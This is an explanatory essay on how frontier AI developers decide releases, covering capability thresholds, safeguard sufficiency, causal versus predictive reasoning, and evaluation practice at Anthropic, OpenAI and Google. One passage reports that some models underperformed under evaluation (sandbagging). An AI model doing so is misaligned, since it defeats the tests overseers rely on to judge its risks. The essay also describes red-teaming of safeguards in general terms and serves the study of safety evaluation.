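# Capability Thresholds and Safeguard Sufficiency in Frontier AI Release Decisions

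## What does a developer decide before releasing a frontier model?

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the limit of what current systems can do. Familiar examples are the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which answer scientific questions, write software and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a synthesis guided by more than 100 experts, calls such systems general-purpose AI because one model performs a wide variety of tasks. That breadth makes release hard to judge, because much of the same virology that helps a graduate student plan an experiment would also help someone trying to grow a dangerous virus at home.

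Before releasing a frontier model, the developer judges whether the model's capabilities have reached a level that could lead to severe harm, and whether the planned safeguards reduce that risk to an acceptable level.

The company makes both judgements first. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published by OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that the company evaluates models and safeguards at each stage from training to public release, and that a model needs a safety review to advance. An internal Safety Advisory Group may review the findings, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI has also recently signed agreements with four independent evaluators, who will see some unreleased models and the systems that monitor them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Governments can also intervene after release. In June 2026 Anthropic,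 the developer of Claude, released Claude Fable 5 to the public, and within days the US government ordered restrictions on it, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*.

### The options

The most open choice, which a developer cannot reverse, is to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that make up the trained model. Anyone can then download the model, alter it and run it on their own machines, where the developer cannot monitor or block what they do.

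More often, the leading companies keep the weights private and offer access through an app or a programming interface, with safeguards between the user and the model. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released new models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

A developer can also restrict who can use a model. According to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026), Google did this on 30 September 2026 with Gemini 4 Argon, its most powerful model, withholding it from the general public for the time being.

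A developer can also delay a release. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that screen conversations for dangerous content, were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He cited no new discovery about what the models can do. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes the passage, but its headline conflates the pause with a separate six-week delay. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the six weeks apply to the early training of Anthropic's next model, which the company moved from November to January.

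A delay gradually becomes withholding when nobody can say what would end it. OpenAI has held back a model called GPT‑6.1 Astra, saying it needs more time to meet its safety standards. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that some staff at both companies doubt whether certain models should ever be released. Her report is evidence of what employees fear, not of what tests have found, but it does show that people inside the companies now consider permanent withholding a real option.

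### The working vocabulary

Most of the terms developers use for these decisions are easiest to understand through a single example. In this hypothetical case, a developer has just finished training a model called Alder and has noticed that it answers questions about viruses unusually well.

Alder's developer has a safety framework, a set of published rules for assessing and managing severe risks from its models. The framework might, for example, require the company to test every new model for its ability to help with biological weapons before any customer uses it. METR, a research organisation that evaluates frontier models, counts twelve companies with such a framework in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). The earliest dates from September 2023.

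Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which are described levels of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) observes that for biology, most published frameworks use slight variations of the same test, which is whether a model can significantly enable people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or deploy biological threats. (The Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.) The developer's finding on that point, called the threshold determination, is that Alder has crossed the threshold, has not crossed it, or may have crossed it. The last of these describes the 2025 releases above.

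The developer bases its determination on safeguards-off testing, which examines a version of the model without refusals or classifiers to learn what the model can do. Testing only the finished product would measure its refusals along with its knowledge. Testers might have a version of Alder that never refuses requests troubleshoot a failing virus culture, then ask virologists to grade its advice. METR reports that OpenAI tested its research agent, deep research, before applying mitigations and judged it close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

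The developer then adds a safeguard package, which consists of refusal training, classifiers, monitoring, access limits and security for the model weights. Alder's package might include training the model to decline questions about making a virus more transmissible, a classifier that cuts off answers on the subject, and fuller access for virologists whose employer the company has verified.

Red-teaming is testing by people who play the adversary. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2025), defines it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". For example, biologists skilled at getting around chatbot restrictions might spend a month trying to extract a usable pathogen protocol from Alder with every safeguard running. If they fail, the developer learns something about its safeguards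 but very little about Alder's underlying capabilities. Red-teaming the protected model therefore cannot replace testing with safeguards off, or vice versa.

Inherent risk is the risk a model would pose without safeguards, and residual risk is what remains with the safeguards in place. For Alder, the inherent risk includes the chance that a version without safeguards would help a would-be attacker complete a laboratory step he would otherwise have failed. The residual risk is the part of that chance that remains with classifiers, monitoring and other safeguards in place.

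Finally, the developer releases the model with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Alder's card would give the model's virology scores and the red team's results, and explain why the company thought it could release the model anyway. Some companies and researchers call much the same document a "model card". *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes these cards as the main way companies disclose a model's capabilities, safety evaluations and mitigations.

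### One model, two judgements

Suppose that in the safeguards-off tests, novices working with Alder get much further in planning the production of a known pathogen than novices with only an internet connection. The developer concludes that Alder has crossed its biological threshold.

The company still does not know whether it may release Alder. If it plans to offer the model through its own app, behind the package above, and a capable red team extracts only fragments in a month of trying, it might reasonably conclude that the residual risk is acceptable. If it plans to publish the weights instead, users can run Alder without the classifier and train the refusals away, and no staff member will see a suspicious conversation. The company should then conclude from the same test results that the release is not safe enough. Alder's ability and the threshold determination are the same under both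 plans, but the plans differ in whether the company can make the sufficiency claim, which is the claim that a safeguard package brings the risk of a given release to an acceptable level.

Open weights are the clearest case, but Alder could also fail if it were available only through the app and the red team found, on its second day, a phrasing that gets past the classifier every time. A somewhat less capable model with an unreliable classifier can therefore pose more residual risk than a more capable model with a reliable one.

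In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and judged it too good at finding software vulnerabilities for general release. In June it released Fable 5 to the public, a model it described as similar in capability, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. It also made a less restricted version called Mythos 5. If that description is right, capability alone cannot explain why Anthropic held one model back and released the other. The comparison is loose, because "similar" is the developer's own word and the announcements were two months apart.

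A sufficiency claim also has a different anatomy from a threshold determination. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets one out in full as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Its top-level claim is that an AI assistant does not increase a class of risks above some threshold T. Three supporting claims carry it:

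- The assistant could push risk above T along only one pathway.
- If the safeguards stay in place and the developer follows its procedures, the risk along that pathway stays below T.
- The developer will in fact keep the safeguards in place, or improve them, for as long as the deployment lasts.

Only the first claim is about what the assistant can do. The second is about the safeguards, and its support includes testing by a red team that has at least the resources of a novice attacker and is paid large sums for getting through. The support also includes the company's commitment to correct the deployment within a month of finding excessive risk, but no test of the model could establish that the company will keep that commitment.

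### The Frontier Model Forum's two kinds of threshold

The Frontier Model Forum's report *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (June 2025) gives the industry's names for this pair, "enabling capability thresholds" and "acceptable training or deployment thresholds". An enabling capability threshold marks abilities that could enable extreme harm if the developer deployed the model without additional safeguards. An acceptable training or deployment threshold is the criterion for whether a model that has crossed the first threshold can be safely deployed, or trained further, once the safeguards are in place. The report also calls the second kind "residual risk thresholds", which is perhaps the clearer label.

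A developer first decides whether the model crosses a capability threshold. If it does, the developer must then decide whether the safeguards suffice. The Frontier Model Forum lists capability assessments as one input to that second decision, along with the expected effectiveness of the safeguards and society's resilience to the harm in question. The Forum is an industry body and its report surveys its own members' practice, so the report is good evidence of how developers describe their decisions but weaker evidence of how they make them.

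The word "threshold" can be confusing because it refers to both a level of capability and a level of risk. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed a set of safety commitments. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) quotes one of these commitments, which allows further development "only if they assess that residual risks would stay below the thresholds". Those thresholds are limits on risk. With good safeguards, Alder would be above its capability threshold and below its risk threshold at the same time, so a headline saying it had "crossed the threshold" would leave readers unsure whether to worry.

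Developers use capability thresholds rather than relying on risk limits alone because risk is hard to estimate for AI, according to the Frontier Model Forum's brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (February 2025). A risk threshold states how likely a harm may be and how large. Aviation regulators can set a permitted probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour because they have long records and well-understood failures. AI developers have neither. The amount of computation used to train a model is simple to measure but a poor indicator of harm, since a small model can be dangerous and a large one benign. The Frontier Model Forum calls capability an "indirect proxy for risk" that is easier to measure than risk and more closely related to harm than computation. It warns that capability thresholds used alone may miss how people will use a system after deployment.

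To set an acceptable level of risk, a developer also has to decide what to measure risk against. It can fix a baseline at some date, say 2023, and hold every later model to it. Or it can count only marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what other available models already make possible. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with no classifier, Alder adds little marginal risk, though its risk against the 2023 baseline has not changed. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a fixed baseline penalises careful companies when others are careless, while counting only marginal risk permits "risk creep", in which many releases, each adding a little risk, together add a great deal. Testing cannot settle how much risk is acceptable, and the Forum says that this needs public discussion as well as technical work.

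Some developers now want to ask earlier whether safeguards are sufficient. On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed that companies demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they build more powerful systems, starting with the ability to reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Asking earlier does not make the question easier to answer. A good enough forecast of Alder's abilities could settle whether it can guide a novice through a virus culture, but whether its safeguards are adequate depends on the effects they have. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether someone can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and on how they test them.

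## Why do some decisions need only a forecast while others need a causal effect?

Economists distinguish prediction problems, which need only an accurate forecast, from causal problems, which need an estimate of what the action itself will change. *Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) illustrates the difference with two policymakers. One faces a drought and must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, so she needs to know whether dancing causes rain. The other sees clouds in the morning and needs only the chance of rain to decide whether to take an umbrella to work.

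### The derivative

Let X₀ be the decision, Y the outcome it depends on (here, rain) and π the payoff, which depends on both. The policymaker wants to know how the payoff changes when the decision changes:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀(Y) + (∂π/∂Y)(∂Y/∂X₀)

The first term, ∂π/∂X₀(Y), is the direct effect of the decision on the payoff, with the rain held fixed. Its size depends on Y, since an umbrella is very useful in a downpour and a nuisance on a dry day. The policymaker already knows how useful an umbrella is in each kind of weather, so she needs only a prediction of the weather to estimate this term.

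The second term covers any effect the decision has by changing the rain. ∂Y/∂X₀ is how much the decision changes the rain, and ∂π/∂Y is how much a change in the rain is worth. Estimating ∂Y/∂X₀ requires causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what would have happened under a different action.

One term is zero in each of the two examples. Carrying an umbrella has no effect on the weather, so ∂Y/∂X₀ = 0 and the second term disappears. A rain dance, assuming it costs nothing, has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so ∂π/∂X₀ = 0 and only the second term remains.

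A prediction problem can also be solved with a wider range of methods, because only the predicted value of Y enters the decision. The forecast has to be accurate, but the forecaster does not need to explain Y correctly. A falling barometer is a good reason to take an umbrella, even though changing the reading would not affect the rain.

Kleinberg and colleagues note that choosing X₀ generally requires solving both problems. Only one problem remains if we assume that one term is zero, so anyone who calls a decision a prediction problem is making that assumption, even if they don't say so.

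### Forecasting who will outlive an operation

A real example is hip and knee replacement, which about 500,000 patients a year receive under Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The operation costs roughly $15,000 and recovery may take months, so it makes sense only for patients who will live long enough to benefit from the new joint.

Kleinberg and colleagues studied 98,090 Medicare patients who had the surgery in 2010. They fitted a statistical model to two-thirds of the patients, using 3,305 variables from insurance claims made before the operation, and tested its predictions on the rest. Overall, 4.2% of the patients died between one and twelve months after surgery, compared with 24.2% of the tenth that the model ranked as riskiest. The researchers estimate that giving this group's operations to eligible patients at moderate risk instead would avert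 10,512 futile operations a year across Medicare.

A further 1.4% of patients died within a month of surgery. The study excluded those deaths because the surgery could have caused them. The decision required a forecast of how long patients would live anyway, and including the month when surgery was most likely to affect survival would have mixed that forecast with the effect of the operation.

This only partly separates the forecast from the effects of surgery, since a complication can still kill someone in the sixth week. The study also relies on causal knowledge from elsewhere, because it assumes that the benefits of joint replacement are well understood and only the patient's lifespan is in doubt. If nobody had known whether joint replacement worked, surgeons could not have used even an excellent mortality forecast to decide whom to operate on. The researchers considered whether the riskiest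 patients might have had the most to gain, but found that signs of need, such as doctor's visits for joint pain, did not vary significantly with predicted risk.

### Safeguards as umbrella and as rain dance

Let X₀ be the decision to apply a safeguard package to the hypothetical Alder. Whether the developer needs only a forecast or a causal effect depends on what Y stands for.

Suppose Y is what Alder can do. Requiring safeguards does not change that. A classifier that cuts off an answer about virus transmissibility leaves the knowledge in the model, just as an umbrella leaves the rain in the sky, so ∂Y/∂X₀ is zero. The threshold question therefore resembles the umbrella. (Many biological thresholds refer to uplift, which is itself a causal quantity, but the action there is giving someone the model, not adding safeguards to it.)

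The resemblance depends on the kind of measure. Retraining Alder from scratch without virology papers would change the ability itself, so the developer would have to test the new model before saying anything about the threshold.

Suppose instead that Y is the harm that follows from the release. The developer applies safeguards to change Y, so it needs to know ∂Y/∂X₀, the effect of the safeguards on that harm. Like the decision about the rain dance, a sufficiency claim depends on a causal effect. If the classifier stops nobody who would otherwise cause harm, it doesn't reduce harm, however accurately the company measured Alder's knowledge of virology.

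Testing Alder with its safeguards off keeps the classifier's effect out of the measurement of Alder's ability, much as excluding the month kept the surgery's effect out of the forecast of lifespan. Unlike that exclusion, relaxing safeguards for a test creates risks of its own. Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation* that an AI system can cause harm during evaluation, even to organisations that have no part in training, testing or hosting it.

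Prediction can still be difficult. Bengio and colleagues report that benchmark scores alone do not reliably predict how models behave in the real world, and that in experiments some models have performed worse under evaluation than in other settings, a pattern called sandbagging. Deciding whether to carry an umbrella requires an accurate forecast, and developers cannot yet be sure that their forecasts of model behavior are accurate.

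### A worked example

A made-up example shows how much a forecast can help the developer decide. Suppose safeguards for Alder cost 10, in any unit the developer chooses. Without them, the expected harm is 1,000 if Alder has crossed its threshold and zero if it has not. Let p be the probability that Alder has crossed the threshold, and let e be the fraction of the harm that the safeguards avert.

The safeguards avert 1,000 × p × e in expected harm, so they are worth their cost of 10 if p > 10/(1,000e). The remaining expected harm is 1,000p(1 − e). Suppose also that the developer will tolerate at most 60 of this remaining harm.

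| Fraction of harm averted (e) | Safeguards pay if p is above | Residual harm if p = 0.5 | Within the tolerance of 60? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.1% | 50 | Yes |
| 0.8 | 1.3% | 100 | No |
| 0.1 | 10% | 450 | No |
| 0.01 | 100% | 495 | No |

How likely it must be that Alder has crossed the threshold before the developer should apply safeguards depends on how much harm the safeguards would avert. If they avert 90% of the harm, the developer should apply them even if the chance is only 2%. If they avert 10%, it should wait until the chance exceeds 10%. If they avert 1%, applying them would only break even if Alder were certain to have crossed the threshold.

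*Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu et al., 2026) makes the same point about the umbrella. A forecast of rain is enough to decide whether to carry one because everyone already knows that umbrellas keep people dry. When nobody knows in advance how a decision will affect the outcome, choosing well requires estimating its causal effect. Likewise, the threshold question is a pure forecast only if the developer takes the safeguards' effect as known. A framework that requires a certain safeguard package above a certain threshold already assumes some value of e.

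The two criteria in the table can also disagree. At p = 0.5 and e = 0.8, the safeguards avert 400 units of harm at a cost of 10, so they are well worth having, but they are not sufficient because they leave 100 units of harm and the tolerance is 60.

Better testing of the model does not resolve this disagreement. Suppose the developer first believes that p is between 40% and 60%, and after months of further evaluation settles on exactly 50%. At e = 0.9, the residual harm was between 40 and 60 before the extra work, so the release was already acceptable. At e = 0.8, it was between 80 and 120, so the release was already unacceptable. The extra evaluation did not change the decision because the decision depended on e, which the developer cannot learn by forecasting p.

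The exception is when p is 6% or less, because the expected harm is then at most 60 even without safeguards. In that case, a confident finding that Alder is far below its threshold would settle both judgements, provided the safeguards do not increase the expected harm. The difficulty arises for models that have crossed a threshold or that the developer cannot show to be below it, which are the models that companies write safeguard packages for.

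### The riskiest case may not be the one where action helps most

Kleinberg and colleagues wrote partly to persuade economists that decisions needing only a forecast, such as whether to carry an umbrella, are common and neglected. Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, accepts that such decisions exist but argues that people too often treat causal problems as forecasting problems. In *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics* (2019), she distinguishes the cases most at risk from those where intervening does the most good. Finding the second group is a causal question and needs different data, often from an experiment.

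Athey's criticism also applies to the surgery study. Almost everyone would agree that a patient who will soon die of something else should not have a hip replaced. But *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot* (Chipman, 2017) reports her argument that the harder problem is ranking the remaining patients by how much they would benefit, which a forecast of death does not do. Athey said that questions about cause and effect are "most of the world." The same article describes a firm trying to keep customers from leaving. When the firm analysed its data more rigorously, it found only a 50% overlap between the customers most likely to leave and those whom an intervention helped most.

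A field experiment with more than 53,000 college students supports her. Athey, Keleher and Spiess (2023), in *Machine Learning Who to Nudge*, studied reminders that encouraged students to renew their financial aid early. In one year, reminding everyone raised early filing by 6.4 percentage points from a baseline of 37%. The researchers found that targeting students with an intermediate predicted chance of filing worked best, while targeting those least likely to file, the obvious way to ration reminders, was detrimental. They estimated that reminding half the students under their preferred rule would achieve about 75% of the benefit of reminding them all.

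Liu, Raji and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems*, express the choice as two rules. Let Y(0) be the outcome without the action and Y(1) the outcome with it, and let X be everything the decision maker knows about the case. Where Y is a harm, the rules are:

- Act on baseline risk: intervene if the expected value of Y(0), given X, is above some level t.
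- Act on effect: intervene if the expected value of Y(0) − Y(1), given X, is above some level t.

A capability threshold is close to a baseline-risk rule, because it calls for stronger safeguards where the unprotected model looks dangerous. That rule can give different advice from one that puts safeguards where they would avert the most harm. Suppose a company has one team of safeguard engineers and two dangerous models, and it plans to publish the weights of the more capable one. Under a baseline-risk rule, the team would work on that model. But anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the team's classifier, so the team may avert far more harm by working on the less capable model, which stays on the company's servers. The more capable model needs a different action, such as keeping its weights private.

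Baseline-risk rules can still be sensible. Raji and colleagues give two reasons for using them in social services: they express a commitment to protecting the people in greatest need, and baseline risk is easier to estimate than an effect. The second reason also applies to frontier AI, where the Frontier Model Forum defends capability thresholds on the ground that capability is easier to measure than risk. That defence is reasonable as long as developers remember that they chose the measure for convenience and still have to estimate the safeguards' effect.

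### Making a prediction is also an intervention

Another criticism comes from Liu and colleagues, who study automated decision systems, which are programs that score people to help judges, doctors or caseworkers make decisions about them. They argue that introducing such a system changes how an organisation makes decisions, so researchers should evaluate it as a policy change. An accurate score may help a great deal or not at all, depending on how people use it.

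Universities and schools have used predictions to find students at risk of dropping out. In a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, a data-driven advising programme raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. An observational study of Wisconsin's early-warning system for school dropouts suggested weak or no effects. In a separate pilot, randomly chosen caseworkers received a tool that recommended programmes for jobseekers but largely ignored it. Raji and colleagues conclude more generally that telling a decision maker the risk is 80% cannot improve the outcome unless it changes a decision.

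Likewise, a determination that Alder has crossed its biological threshold protects people only if it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as delaying the release or strengthening the classifier. The evidence from schools and job centres does not show how AI companies respond to their own findings, but it is a reason to check whether they respond.

A forecast can also change the thing it measures. Athey gives the example of lenders who score borrowers from mobile phone data. Once borrowers learn which habits improve their score, they can imitate them without becoming more likely to repay. Developers face a similar temptation if a high test score commits them to expensive safeguards, because they can choose easier tests or put less effort into drawing out the model's abilities. The umbrella comparison is weak here because a forecast does not change the weather.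 Requiring safeguards for Alder does not change Alder's abilities, but a standing rule that requires them above a threshold may affect how the company builds and tests its next model.

### Is a sufficiency claim also a forecast?

Someone might object that the distinction between a forecast and a causal effect is just a matter of words. A developer who says that Alder's safeguards are sufficient is predicting that little harm will follow from the release, and events may confirm or refute that prediction, just as they would a forecast of rain.

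The objection is right that a sufficiency claim is a forecast, but it is a forecast of harm under a particular action. In the notation above, inherent risk is the expected value of Y(0) and residual risk is the expected value of Y(1), so the developer is forecasting Y(1). Liu and colleagues describe statistical models that make this kind of forecast, predicting the outcome separately for each action an institution might take. Estimating these outcomes from past data has different requirements from making an ordinary forecast.

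Athey illustrates the difference with hotels. Suppose an analyst has records of room prices and occupancy. She can use a competitor's posted price to estimate how full the competitor is tonight, because hotels raise their prices as they fill up. But the same records could badly mislead her about what would happen if her own hotel raised all its prices by 5%, because prices and occupancy rise together in the data even though raising prices does not fill rooms.

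Records of past AI releases could be misleading in the same way. Companies tend to put their strongest safeguards on their most capable models, which may also attract the most determined attackers. The records might then show more attempted misuse where safeguards were stronger. That pattern could help predict where the next attempt will occur, but it would be wrong to conclude that removing the safeguards would reduce misuse.

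To get from past data to the effect of an action, an analyst has to make assumptions. Liu and colleagues set out the usual ones, and each is hard to defend for safeguards:

- Consistency means that the outcome on record for an action is the outcome which that action produces. If a company retrains its classifier every month, its records for "the classifier" describe several different safeguards.
- No interference means that treating one case does not affect the outcome of another. An attacker whom Alder's classifier blocks may simply turn to a rival's model.
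- Overlap means that every kind of case has some chance of receiving each action. If companies never release highly capable models unprotected, there is nothing with which to compare the protected ones.
- Unconfoundedness means that, among cases that look alike in the data, the choice of action is as good as random. Companies choose their safeguards according to how worried they are, often for reasons that no dataset contains.

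More data of the same kind does not remove the need for these assumptions, and Athey notes that analysts generally cannot test them from the data, even with an infinite amount of it. Analysts usually check a forecast by holding back some cases and seeing how well the model predicts them. That check doesn't work for a causal effect because nobody can observe the same case both with and without the safeguards.

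Blocking a request also means losing evidence about what the user would have done with an answer. Raji and colleagues describe the equivalent problem in the courts, where a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have appeared for trial. If a developer's classifier refuses a question about culturing a virus, the developer never learns whether the user was a student writing an essay or someone who would have gone on to hurt people.

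To show that residual risk is acceptable, a developer strictly needs only a forecast of Y(1), the harm with safeguards on, and not the difference between Y(1) and Y(0), but for a frontier model that forecast depends on a causal assumption. With a long record of similar models, similar attackers and the same safeguards, the developer could forecast next year's harm from last year's without estimating what the safeguards contributed. Insurers forecast house fires in roughly this way, without working out how many fires each smoke alarm prevented. A frontier model, however, is by definition unlike most earlier models. A developer that extrapolates to Alder from weaker models has to assume that the safeguards will work equally well on a more capable model and against people with more reason to defeat them.

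Sometimes an experiment can replace the assumptions. *Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents, which carry out tasks through a long series of actions. In one test, an agent handled customer orders for a simulated shop. Each time it proposed an action such as cancelling an order, the experimenters chose at random whether a reviewer checked the proposal first or the action went ahead without review. They then recorded whether the agent completed the task. Benchmark records of the same agent could show where it tends to fail, but not, by themselves, whether a review at that point would have helped.

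Reviewing several kinds of order handling increased the agent's success. In a second set of tasks, the effect of reviewing varied with the agent and the type of ability, and Sawarni and colleagues report that the method can identify where a review may help performance and where it may harm it. They also found that the value of a single review depends on which reviews come later, so the gain from a reviewing policy is not generally the sum of the gains from its steps. These results are a reason not to treat e as a fixed property of a safeguard, since it combines everything from how often a classifier catches a request to what the blocked person does next.

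Their experiment worked because the researchers could score the outcome of each trial, and a failed order in a simulated shop hurts nobody. A developer could run a similar randomised experiment to learn whether a second reviewer catches more dangerous answers from Alder. It could not ethically remove the safeguards for half its users to see how many build a weapon, and the comparison would probably show nothing anyway because the event is so rare. For the most severe harms, the developer can run experiments on the steps leading to the harm, but it has to argue from those results to the harm itself.

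## What evidence shows that a model has crossed a capability threshold?

Developers test abilities related to building a weapon, then judge what the results imply about what people could achieve with a model without safeguards. They cannot check this forecast directly, because that would require someone to build a weapon.

### From threat model to finding

Anthropic published most of the steps it followed to assess Claude Opus 4.6, which it released in February 2026. It began with threat models, which are accounts of who might cause harm and what help they would need. The model's system card describes one biological threat model for people with roughly an undergraduate science degree and another for state weapons programmes with moderate resources. Anthropic calls the threshold for substantially helping such a state programme CBRN-4, after chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

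Developers with a written threat model must still decide how much help from a model counts and what to compare it with. The Frontier Model Forum notes that its members' biological thresholds all require "significant", "meaningful" or "material" help, and that developers must judge for themselves how much that is. In May 2025 its members also used different baselines: Anthropic measured help against the online resources of 2023, OpenAI against the tools of 2021, and Amazon against whatever else was publicly available. The same model could therefore cross one company's threshold and stay below another's.

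The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared developers' 2025 frameworks and found no clear mapping from Anthropic's or OpenAI's thresholds to particular tests. xAI was the exception, with a target that its model answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. But that target measures how often the model refuses, so a very capable model could meet it by declining to answer.

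Proxy tests stand in for the real task. Anthropic's testers look for bottlenecks, the steps where would-be attackers usually fail. In one test, the model must plan how to acquire a virus and write the laboratory protocols. In another, it must design DNA fragments that would assemble into a virus and evade the screening that DNA suppliers use.

The testers then try to draw out the model's best performance, which is called elicitation. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Opus 4.6 (versions saved during training), including some not trained to refuse requests. It gave them search and biology software, rewrote prompts after failures, and reported the highest score any snapshot achieved.

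Finally, people weigh the results. More than a dozen outside experts probed Opus 4.6, an internal team criticised the assessment, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decided that the model had not crossed CBRN-4. This step requires judgement however good the tests are because, as the Frontier Model Forum points out, no single evaluation is likely to settle the matter and nobody yet knows which combination would.

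### Ruling out and ruling in

Evaluators use a rule-out test to try to show that a model is below a capability threshold. The test checks for a capability that a dangerous model would need, so a model that fails is probably not dangerous, but one that passes may still lack other capabilities it would need. A rule-in test is harder because it is meant to show that a model is above the threshold, so passing it is a reason for concern.

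Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model, Alder, has some dangerous ability. It gives Alder an easy test that a model with the ability would pass 98% of the time and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. If Alder fails, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 1%. If Alder passes, the chance rises only to 29%.

On a hard test, unlike an easy one, a pass is stronger evidence than a failure. If a model with the ability passes half the time and a model without it passes only 2% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model has the ability from 20% to 86%, while a failure lowers it only to 11%. A developer that runs only hard tests will therefore struggle to show that a model is safe, though easy tests alone can never show that it is dangerous.

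Anthropic sometimes puts both kinds on one scale. In its virology planning tasks, a score below 50% rules out the lower biological threshold, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and anything between calls for more testing. Opus 4.6 scored 79% on the influenza task and 90% on the task involving a SARS coronavirus. Even the higher score does not settle whether the model has crossed the threshold, because Anthropic's executives decide that. The DNA test had a clearer result. The models could design fragments that assembled or fragments that evaded screening, but none could reliably design fragments that did both.

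### Alert thresholds and safety buffers

Models improve between rounds of testing as developers train them further and users find better tools for them. A developer that waits for clear evidence that a model has crossed the threshold may therefore learn that the model is dangerous months after it became so.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, sets an alert threshold below its capability thresholds, which it calls critical capability levels. The February 2025 version of its safety framework describes "early warning evaluations". A model that reaches the alert threshold on these tests may reach a critical capability level before the next round of tests. The gap between the two is a safety buffer, which Google DeepMind had already promised in the framework's first version in May 2024.

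An alert is therefore a reason to investigate further, and a model can trigger one without crossing the capability threshold. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro triggered an alert for cyberattacks but did not cross the threshold, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary of Google's disclosure. In April 2026, Google DeepMind added an earlier tier, "tracked capability levels", in some domains. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes the new tier but criticizes the framework for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

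To decide how wide a buffer should be, a developer has to forecast how fast its models will improve. Anthropic's original policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In the October 2024 entry of its online policy history, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges that its evaluations in one domain were not designed to establish that buffer. It could not confidently predict buffers with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Anthropic thought the risk was minimal because capabilities were then rising fairly smoothly with scale.

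### When nobody can rule the capability out

In July 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that could browse the web and carry out tasks on a computer. The company rated it "High" in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is how it defines that threshold. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT agent reports mixed results:

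| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 350 questions on troubleshooting virology experiments | No better than earlier models, though all of them beat the average human score of 40% |
| 108 questions on faulty laboratory protocols | Best of the models tested, but below the median PhD scientist (42%) |
| Questions on tacit knowledge, which people usually learn only by doing the work | Better than 80% of PhD experts, but below the experts' consensus answers |
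| Ten questions needing a deep literature search, chosen by the biosecurity group SecureBio | 4 correct, against an average of 1.5 for OpenAI's earlier model o3 |
| Three to five hours of probing by each of seven experts | Average success rating of about 7.7 out of 10, with mistakes that could set a semi-experienced user back by months |

None of these results shows that a novice could make a weapon, and the experts thought that inexperienced users would still need laboratory skills. But OpenAI had already described o3 as "on the cusp" of the threshold in April. It reasoned that several recent improvements could together carry a model across the threshold, even though each might look minor. A developer that checks only whether each model is much better than the previous one would miss this cumulative effect.

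Boaz Barak, a researcher at OpenAI, said that releasing the model without comprehensive safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). He also said the company could not be sure that the model was dangerous. These statements are consistent because releasing a model without safeguards can be irresponsible even when it is uncertain whether the model is dangerous.

A developer that treats a threshold as crossed when nobody can rule it out is judging that releasing a dangerous model without safeguards is worse than adding them to a harmless one, which wastes engineering time and blocks some legitimate virologists. When the potential harm is large and the safeguards are effective and have few drawbacks, even a small chance that the model is dangerous is enough to justify them. In the earlier worked example, a chance as low as 1.1% was enough, and Alder's is still 1.2% after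 it failed the easy test above.

One weakness of the rule is that "cannot rule out" has no numerical threshold, and a company with poor tests can rule out very little. The rule also makes the rating less informative. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the same rating a few weeks later, and the GPT-5 system card again reports no definitive evidence. Someone who reads "High" on both cards learns that the safeguards are on, but not how dangerous OpenAI thinks either model is. Still, the rule puts the burden of uncertainty on the company, which could reduce it. NTI, a security organisation that works on nuclear and biological threats, called OpenAI's approach a model for other developers.

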